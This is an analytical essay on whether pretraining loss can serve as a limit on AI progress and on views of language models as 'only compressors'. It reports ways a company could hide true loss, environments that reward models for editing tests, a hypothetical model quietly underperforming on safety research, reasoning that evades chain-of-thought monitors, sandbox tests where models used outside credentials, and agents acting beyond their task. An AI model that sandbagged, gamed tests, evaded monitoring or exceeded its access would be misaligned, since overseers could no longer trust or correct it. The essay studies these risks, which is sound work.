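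The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model, so that model doesn't account for the steep line. But only some of the 13 models come after the break, so the later slope of 7.1 is less certain than it looks. The chart also places models by release or evaluation date, so a company's progress would seem to speed up if it began releasing models sooner after training them. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger budgets.

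The measurements are also in some doubt. Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase, passes on a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually produces fewer tokens, which raises the average loss per token. If GPT-4o's tokenizer produced 5 percent fewer tokens on this code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have scored 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change would have hidden some progress around 2024, but it would not explain a fall that began in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again in the other direction.

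The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. One criticism is that OpenAI measured loss on code, and recent models were trained more heavily on code than older ones. Mowshowitz doubts that this accounts for the curve but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

The best evidence on this point comes from other companies' models. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested 19 open-weight models on three mixtures of text: web pages, code and miscellaneous material. All of the text was newer than the models' training data, and Ivanov adjusted the scores so that they did not depend on the tokenizer. Results on the three mixtures were strongly correlated, which makes it less likely that code is a misleading choice in general but doesn't rule out that OpenAI changed its training data in early 2026.

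Even if the acceleration is entirely real, its size relative to the loss that could still be removed is hard to judge, because nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code. If the entropy were 0.6 nats per token, the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the loss above the entropy, compared with about a quarter if the entropy were 0.3.

### Equal loss and unequal ability

Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss on OpenAI's chart hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the finished models improved greatly. Nearly all of that progress must have come from post-training and from the move to reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

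In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, based the company's reply to OpenAI on cases like this. Kaplan also published Anthropic's own loss curve. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can't compare the two companies' figures directly, but they can compare each model's loss with its ability.

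For ability, Kaplan used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

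The losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all lie between 0.902 and 0.904, yet their scores differ by 22 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic's models also differ in score at nearly identical losses, though by less, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140.

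Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. This fits the view that reward training reweights the base model's outputs. A base model that can find a correct proof once in a thousand attempts already has most of the ability it needs, and its loss reflects that. Reward training can then make the rare success routine with a change of about ten bits, which the pretraining loss doesn't capture because developers measure it on the base model. Reasoning models also do much more computation per answer, which reweighting short answers would not provide.

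The lower bound, however, applies to what someone could elicit from the base model. A low loss on code means that someone could probably get the base model to program well, but the finished product might not, since a developer could post-train it badly or train it to refuse.

Loss is still useful. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The disagreement is about what happens when a government or a group of companies uses loss as a limit.

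### Limits on loss

Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because it's a single number that developers already compute, and it has outlasted many benchmarks. It also reflects efficiency gains that a limit on computing power would not reflect. According to Faisal, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations in training, far less than outsiders had assumed.

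Kaplan's table suggests that a limit on loss would still allow a lot of progress. Ivanov tried to estimate how much, using the 19 open-weight models, which were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to a trillion weights. A linear formula predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date, with an $R^2$ of 0.90. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. This is about 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved over the same period, so about half of that pace remained without any improvement in loss. The 95 percent confidence interval for this share is wide, from 35 to 75 percent.

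If the estimate carried over to the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it does, and there is some reason to think the effect would be smaller. OpenAI released o3 less than a year after GPT-4o, and a gain of 22 points in that time is about three times the rate Ivanov found at fixed loss. Part of that gain came from the one-time switch to reasoning models. Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the effect of the switch. But companies that could no longer improve their base models would have a strong reason to look for another such change.

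Kaplan similarly predicts that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning if only pretraining were limited. This worries Kaplan, who thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports that Anthropic has several thousand reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with automatic scoring) and has evidence that flawed ones helped cause some recent incidents. An example of a flawed environment would be a task that gives full reward to a model that edits the tests.

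A company could also evade the limit by making its model's loss look worse than it is. The simplest way is to mix the model's predictions with uniform guesses, as Lotfi and colleagues did to get a bounded loss for their generalization guarantees. If the company replaces each of the model's probabilities with 86 percent of itself plus a small equal share for every token in the vocabulary, the log-perplexity rises by up to 0.15, which would bring a model at 0.76 back to roughly GPT-4's level. The mixture can be removed with one line of code, leaving the model's abilities intact.

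*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that easily, and they would probably catch the uniform guesses too. Choices that a company might make for honest reasons are harder to deal with. It could switch to predicting several tokens at once, adopt an unusual tokenizer, or train on data that worsen the model's loss on the shared test in a way that is hard to undo. Larsen and colleagues think that auditors might have to read the training code and retrain models to bring out hidden abilities, and that it may sometimes be unclear what counts as gaming.

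They worry more about unused progress. Under a limit on loss, researchers would keep discovering better training methods without applying them. Someone could steal those methods, or a company that broke the agreement could use them to catch up with the old trend very quickly. They also think it is plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could find ways to build smarter systems within the limit.

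They still favor the proposal because delaying progress gives people more time, even if some of the delay disappears later, and because amending a standard that companies had already accepted would be easier than negotiating a new one. They don't consider it a serious obstacle that each company measures loss on different data, since a third party could build a shared test set. Their preferred version would also restrict progress in training algorithms.

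Kaplan would add other measurements. Besides a capability score for the finished model, Faisal lists tests of whether the model can evade safety monitors and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check these figures on models that outsiders can't use. This conflicts only partly with Pachocki's idea, because Pachocki had asked for "other measurements" from the start and had named progress outside pretraining as a difficulty. Kaplan's case against making loss the only limit is stronger than the case for it, and I know of nobody who fully defends a loss-only limit.

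### Reasoning that is not written out

Loss may be more informative about a model's ability to reason in its activations, without writing out the steps. When a reasoning model writes out its steps before answering, in a chain of thought, people or other models can check them for signs of trouble. A model that can do the same work in its activations is harder to monitor.

Pretraining loss roughly measures how well a model reasons without writing out its steps. A base model predicts each token of the test text in a single pass and can't write notes for itself first. The overfeed.news summary reports Pachocki's point that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity. If a line of code depends on a calculation that the programmer didn't write down, the model can predict the line well only by doing the calculation internally. We should therefore expect models with a lower loss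 to be better at reasoning without a chain of thought.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI paper by Wang, Low, Pachocki and colleagues, reports that lower base-model perplexity and some changes in architecture improve the ability of OpenAI's models to reason without a chain of thought. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability, and urges all the leading companies to publish the relationship for their models.

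This is a reason to limit how low pretraining loss can go even if loss is a poor measure of overall capability, because a limit would slow the growth of reasoning that nobody can read. But Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. A company that turned from pretraining to reinforcement learning might therefore get models that reason in writing but have more control over what they write. Wang and colleagues call both of their measures imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but both suggest that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

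### A drop in effort that loss would miss

Some changes in behavior would be even harder to detect from a loss figure. For example, a hypothetical coding model might do worse work whenever a prompt describes the task as safety research, without mentioning that it is holding back. It might complete 20 percent of the graded items when the stated purpose is to make AI more capable, but only 10 percent when the same tasks are described as safety research.

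The safety label halves the model's output, but the two success rates are only about 0.05 bits apart per item, so detecting the difference from code length alone would take many items. If the gap arose during reinforcement learning, it would not show up in pretraining loss, because developers measure that loss on the base model.

Such a gap could be described briefly in terms of aims, because the model's behavior would depend on what the work is for. But the gap wouldn't establish that the model has the hidden goal some safety researchers have predicted, or that any reward had favored sabotage. Training could have strengthened a scruple about some of the work, or taught the model on unrelated tasks that a plausible excuse earns more reward than an admission. The success rates would look the same in either case.

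## What follows from calling a model "only a compressor"

When someone mentions a model's scruples or aims, people often reply that it is only a text predictor, or only a compressor. The best-known versions of this reply draw different conclusions from that claim, and most of them hold that language models can do serious harm.

### Parrots, photocopies and markets

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) describe a language model as a system that stitches words together according to how they combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". They argue that people understand a text by working out what its writer believes and intends, and do this automatically even when there is no writer. A language model trains on the words alone, so on their account it has no intent to communicate and no model of the world or of its reader.

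Bender and colleagues think such models can still do harm. Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man because translation software had turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. The software had no hostile intent, but its fluent output misled the people who read it. Bender and colleagues also warn that language models can amplify the prejudices in their data, reveal personal information and give extremists a cheap way to produce propaganda.

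Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, opens with a photocopier error. In 2013 a German construction company copied a floor plan with three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters, and the copy gave all three as 14.13. The copier had saved space by storing similar-looking patches only once. Readers would have distrusted blurry numbers, but these were sharp, so the error was hard to notice. Chiang sees a chatbot's invented facts as the same kind of error, and thinks that chatbots seem to understand their material mainly because they rephrase it.

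This is lossy compression, which discards some of the original, whereas a language model with an arithmetic coder restores every character. The two descriptions are compatible because the coder works from a file that supplies whatever the model's predictions missed. Llama 2 needed an 89-megabyte file to restore a gigabyte of Wikipedia. A chatbot answers without such a file, so it fills the gaps with whatever is likely.

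*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares models to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses many facts about production into one number that buyers can use, and a language model condenses a mass of human writing in a similar way. Shalizi (2025), one of the paper's four authors, says such models are less like minds than a new form of information retrieval. The paper concludes that large models are not agents and that more data and computing power won't make them agents, though it accepts that some other artificial system might become one. It argues that talk of superintelligence distracts from who owns the models, who loses work and whether culture becomes more uniform.

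### Shannon without Solomonoff

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) give the most technical version in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. Minimizing log loss rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its training text, and the formula doesn't give shorter programs more weight. A low loss therefore doesn't show that a model predicts as Solomonoff's mixture would. They accept that a trained network could still have learned a procedure of that kind, so the paper's claim is weaker than its title suggests.

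They also report how well 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, predicted digits generated by simple programs. They compared the models with a basic code that uses only how often each digit has occurred so far. The regret bound guarantees that a mixture giving this code a weight of 0.1 never falls more than $\log_2 10\approx3.32$ bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the code and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. Over 256 digits, the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further behind.

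As the paper says, a mixture that gave the basic code a smaller weight would also settle this way. A gap of 7 to 13 bits corresponds to a weight between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 8,000. So for the three best models, the test rules out a particular starting weight, not mixtures in general. Digit streams from random programs are also rare in ordinary text, so we would expect models to adapt to them slowly.

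The paper also criticizes the idea of the Singularity, in which self-improving machines set off runaway progress. A new model trained only to imitate the old one's output can at best reproduce the old one's probabilities. With a limited number of samples, successive models will gradually lose variety. For example, if each generation consists of 1,000 samples drawn from the one before, the chance that two random samples differ falls on average by a thousandth of its value per generation. After 1,000 generations, it averages 37 percent of its original value.

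An outside check changes the result. Zenil and colleagues gave a program the first eight bits of 48 sequences and let it search 11,250 simple mechanisms for the one that had produced each sequence. The program then added one bit of evidence in each of 14 rounds.

| Source of each new bit | Accuracy on the continuation | Correct mechanism found |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
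| The true value at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true value where the program was least certain | 100% | 100% |

In all three cases the program's answer agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so this agreement was no sign of progress.

The result counts against improvement by pure self-imitation, but leading developers don't depend on that. Reward training uses outside checks such as software tests, and people provide other checks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. People still chose the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Zenil and colleagues themselves say that systems such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra are no longer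 purely statistical language models.

Chiang proposed a related test. Saving a JPEG repeatedly makes it blurrier, so the analogy would no longer apply if companies could train new models on text from old ones without losing quality. In reward training, models already learn from their own answers, although only after those answers are scored. By Chiang's standard, the analogy is therefore at least partly out of date.

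### What the objective leaves open

The main reply to all these descriptions is that a training objective doesn't determine what the trained system computes. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call it the redescription fallacy to argue that a system can't have an ability because its operations can be described in simpler terms. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony, since it is only hammers hitting strings, and a brain couldn't think, since it is only neurons firing. The argument needs the further premise that nothing made of such operations could have the ability.

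For example, the description "it only predicts the answer" was equally true of the grokking networks when they had memorized their sums and after they had learned to add.

Bender and colleagues add the premise that a system can't get a model of the world from words alone. The evidence on this is mixed. Andreas's network inferred what kind of writer had produced each article, but the transformer that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly had not learned Newton's law of force. Both systems were predictors, so researchers had to look inside them or test them on new tasks to find out what they had learned.

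Pointing out the redescription fallacy leaves open whether models understand anything, and Millière and Buckner don't claim otherwise. Their default hypothesis is that a model resembles Blockhead, a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981 that looks up a stored reply to anything people might say. A complete table of replies is physically impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a model could still answer many common questions by copying from its training text, so the hypothesis has to be tested one ability at a time.

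Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that a product's function can change when its makers redesign it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy once its makers started improving it as a toy, with colors and molds. WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never redesigned it for that. Language models are more like Play-Doh, because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

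This is a good reason to stop calling a finished chatbot "just" a next-token predictor. But it doesn't apply to a model straight from pretraining, and it concerns what a system is for, which may differ from what it computes. Grzankowski and colleagues also correctly point out that models use long stretches of context and learn how tokens relate to one another. Someone who calls them next-token predictors can accept this, because predicting the next token well requires both.

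### Do organisms only maximize fitness?

Calling a model "only a compressor" is like saying that organisms only maximize fitness. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants, but a squirrel burying nuts acts on hunger, habit and a memory for places, without calculating how many descendants it will have. People also evolved by natural selection, yet many use contraception to have fewer children. Selection explains how animals came to have their traits, but predicting what a particular squirrel will do requires studying how squirrels behave.

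Grzankowski and colleagues make the comparison more exact. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the weight on a response grows in proportion to its success, just as a trait's share of a population grows with the number of offspring it brings. If two responses or traits start out equally common and one is twice as successful, it will be about 1,000 times as common as the other after ten training steps or generations.

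The analogy is weaker for pretraining, for two reasons. First, evolution shapes a human brain through a genome of about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes, and the rest depends on development and learning. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights directly, so the objective controls behavior much more tightly on inputs like the training data. The second reason, which matters more for goals, is that animals acted on the world while selection was shaping them, and those that steered events to their advantage left more offspring. A model's predictions during pretraining have no effect on what it reads next.

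The comparison with evolution supports the claim that an objective doesn't determine what a system computes, but it doesn't show that pretraining must produce drives. The comparison is more informative about reward training, where a model's actions do affect its score.

### Can a compressor produce anything new?

A decompressor can produce text that nobody compressed. If it receives random bits instead of a compressed file, it generates text according to the model's probabilities, and nearly every long passage will be new. Zenil and colleagues rightly give little weight to novelty that is this easy to produce. One of Chiang's own examples shows a more significant kind. The best way to compress a file of a million arithmetic problems is probably to write a calculator program, which can also solve problems that were never in the file. Chiang's complaint was that GPT-3 had not learned such a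 procedure, since it got only about 10 percent of five-digit sums right.

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test because they have no published solution to rephrase. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an internal model solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of errors. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent of them.

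The Xena Project reported in November 2026 that about 45 percent of the papers came with code for a proof checker. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so fluent wording doesn't help. OpenAI had also published formal proofs with an earlier set of ten results, each of which cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) complained that OpenAI hadn't said how many failed attempts it made in getting those ten. For the October release, OpenAI did say how many problems it had tried.

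Even if theorems are implicit in the axioms, it takes work to derive them. In an example from Zenil and colleagues, a list of 1,024 positions contains a single mark. The list fully determines where the mark is, which is 10 bits of information, but someone who has checked only half of the positions has gained 5.5 of those bits on average and has to check more to get the rest. A proof likewise makes available something that was already determined, and if that doesn't count as new, human mathematicians have never produced anything new either.

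A better objection is that the model has probably had reward training as well as pretraining, so its proofs don't show what text prediction alone could achieve. That may be right, but if so, "only a compressor" doesn't accurately describe the systems people are arguing about.

### Can a compressor have goals?

Orseau and colleagues count AlphaGo's move-proposing network as an agent. The same network gives a probability to every legal move in Go, so with an arithmetic coder it would also compress records of expert games well. Any system that assigns probabilities to its next step can serve as a compressor, so being a compressor doesn't rule out having a goal.

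The inference holds for a pretrained model that only scores existing text, because such a model can't affect anything. It fails once a program samples from the model and acts on the output. Trained models have planned a rhyme before writing the line, and have predicted coin-flip outcomes that match the Assistant's preferences. These findings are modest, and neither shows that a model has a lasting goal, but calling a model a compressor is no reason to dismiss them.

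Farrell and Shalizi returned to the subject in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, which calls it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They add that language models aren't optimizers, and that being an optimizer is different from having weights adjusted by one. That distinction is correct, and Hubinger and colleagues start from it too, but they then ask whether the adjusted network might also search for good outcomes. Distinguishing the network from the optimizer that adjusted it doesn't settle what the network itself does.

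### Can it be dangerous without a motive?

The photocopier changed the floor plan although it had no goals and nobody had misused it. A language model that can run commands has far more ways to cause damage. Grzankowski and colleagues write that if models were just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see how they could threaten humanity's existence. They reject the premise, but the inference is doubtful too. If a model accurately predicted what a skilled attacker would type next, and a program typed it into a real computer, the attack would work as well as if the attacker had typed it.

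Anthropic has measured a milder form of this. It placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and the earlier Mythos 5 in 39 percent. All three could serve as compressors, so calling them that can't explain why Mythos 5's rate was more than twelve times that of Mythos 5.2. The difference must come from something in how Anthropic built or trained them.

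The results don't show that any of the models wanted to escape. A model may take a password within reach just to finish its assigned task. The low figure is also hard to interpret, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict.

At least one case has occurred outside such tests. In what *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went beyond their task and against the spirit of their training. Whether such agents had goals in a philosopher's sense would matter little to the people whose systems they entered or changed.

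### What the deflationary descriptions get right

These descriptions still help guard against reading human motives into text. When Claude wrote a plan to make paperclips, for example, it more likely borrowed the plan from writing about dangerous AI than revealed a goal of its own. This kind of misreading is tempting because, as Bender and colleagues explain, readers picture an author behind any fluent text, whether or not there is one.

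Calling a model only a compressor also directs attention to its data and to the people in charge. Bender and colleagues want developers to collect only as much text as they can document, because nobody can trace a harmful pattern to its source in an undocumented collection. Farrell and Shalizi describe how traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect each load. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed good wheat with poor wheat until the blend just reached a higher grade, and kept a profit that farmers thought was theirs. The grades were a lossy summary, and the people who controlled the summary gained from what it left out. One can ask who gains from what a model's training data leaves out without deciding whether the model has a mind.

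Farrell and colleagues, who hold the cultural-technology view, also expect models to be least accurate in situations that are rare in their data. This fits the mathematics, because a low average loss guarantees least about rare situations. They worry that this weakness could make culture more uniform. Farrell and Shalizi add that models may do badly with situations that are new or that mainly concern small groups of people. The same weakness is a reason to worry about agents in unfamiliar situations, although Farrell and colleagues don't draw that conclusion.

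### From "compression is intelligence" to forecasts of doom

The opposite error is to treat good compression as a sign of danger. Even if compression is intelligence, it doesn't follow that a falling loss means growing intelligence, or that a sufficiently intelligent system will pursue its own ends and overpower people. tufazip ranked second on a major benchmark for compressing Wikipedia, and it poses no such danger. Even for large models, loss is a rough guide to ability after reward training, and ability doesn't determine how a system will use it. Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessors at finding security flaws, yet it left the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 did.

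Pachocki's essay contains some of the most alarming forecasts from inside a leading AI company. Pachocki expects AI systems to drive more and more of their own development, and some agents to pursue their own objectives by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing people. Pachocki has elsewhere described modern AI as training a compressor, but these forecasts are based on OpenAI's internal results and recent incidents. That is the right kind of evidence, though outsiders can't check much of it. Pachocki also admits that there is no satisfactory theory of generalization, so theory can't justify confidence that such agents will behave well or badly.

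Each description makes some questions about risk easier to see and others easier to overlook.

| Description | Questions it helps with | Questions it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic parrot | Whose prejudices are in the data? Who is responsible for a false statement? | What can the model do once it has access to tools? |
| Blurry JPEG | Which facts will be wrong, and will readers notice? | Can the model solve problems that no page in its training data solves? |
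| Cultural technology | Who owns the models, and who loses work? | What will an agent do in hours of work with little supervision? |
| Lossy Shannon compressor | Will training on a model's own output improve it? | How fast can models improve when tests and proof checkers select the output? |
| "Compression is intelligence" | How capable might the next base model be? | What will the model use its abilities for, and who will give it access? |

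Questions from several rows apply to the sandbox results. An operator can ask who left the credentials within the model's reach, and can remove them without any theory of what the model is. To find out whether the model would take them when it doesn't suspect a test, the operator would have to observe that model.
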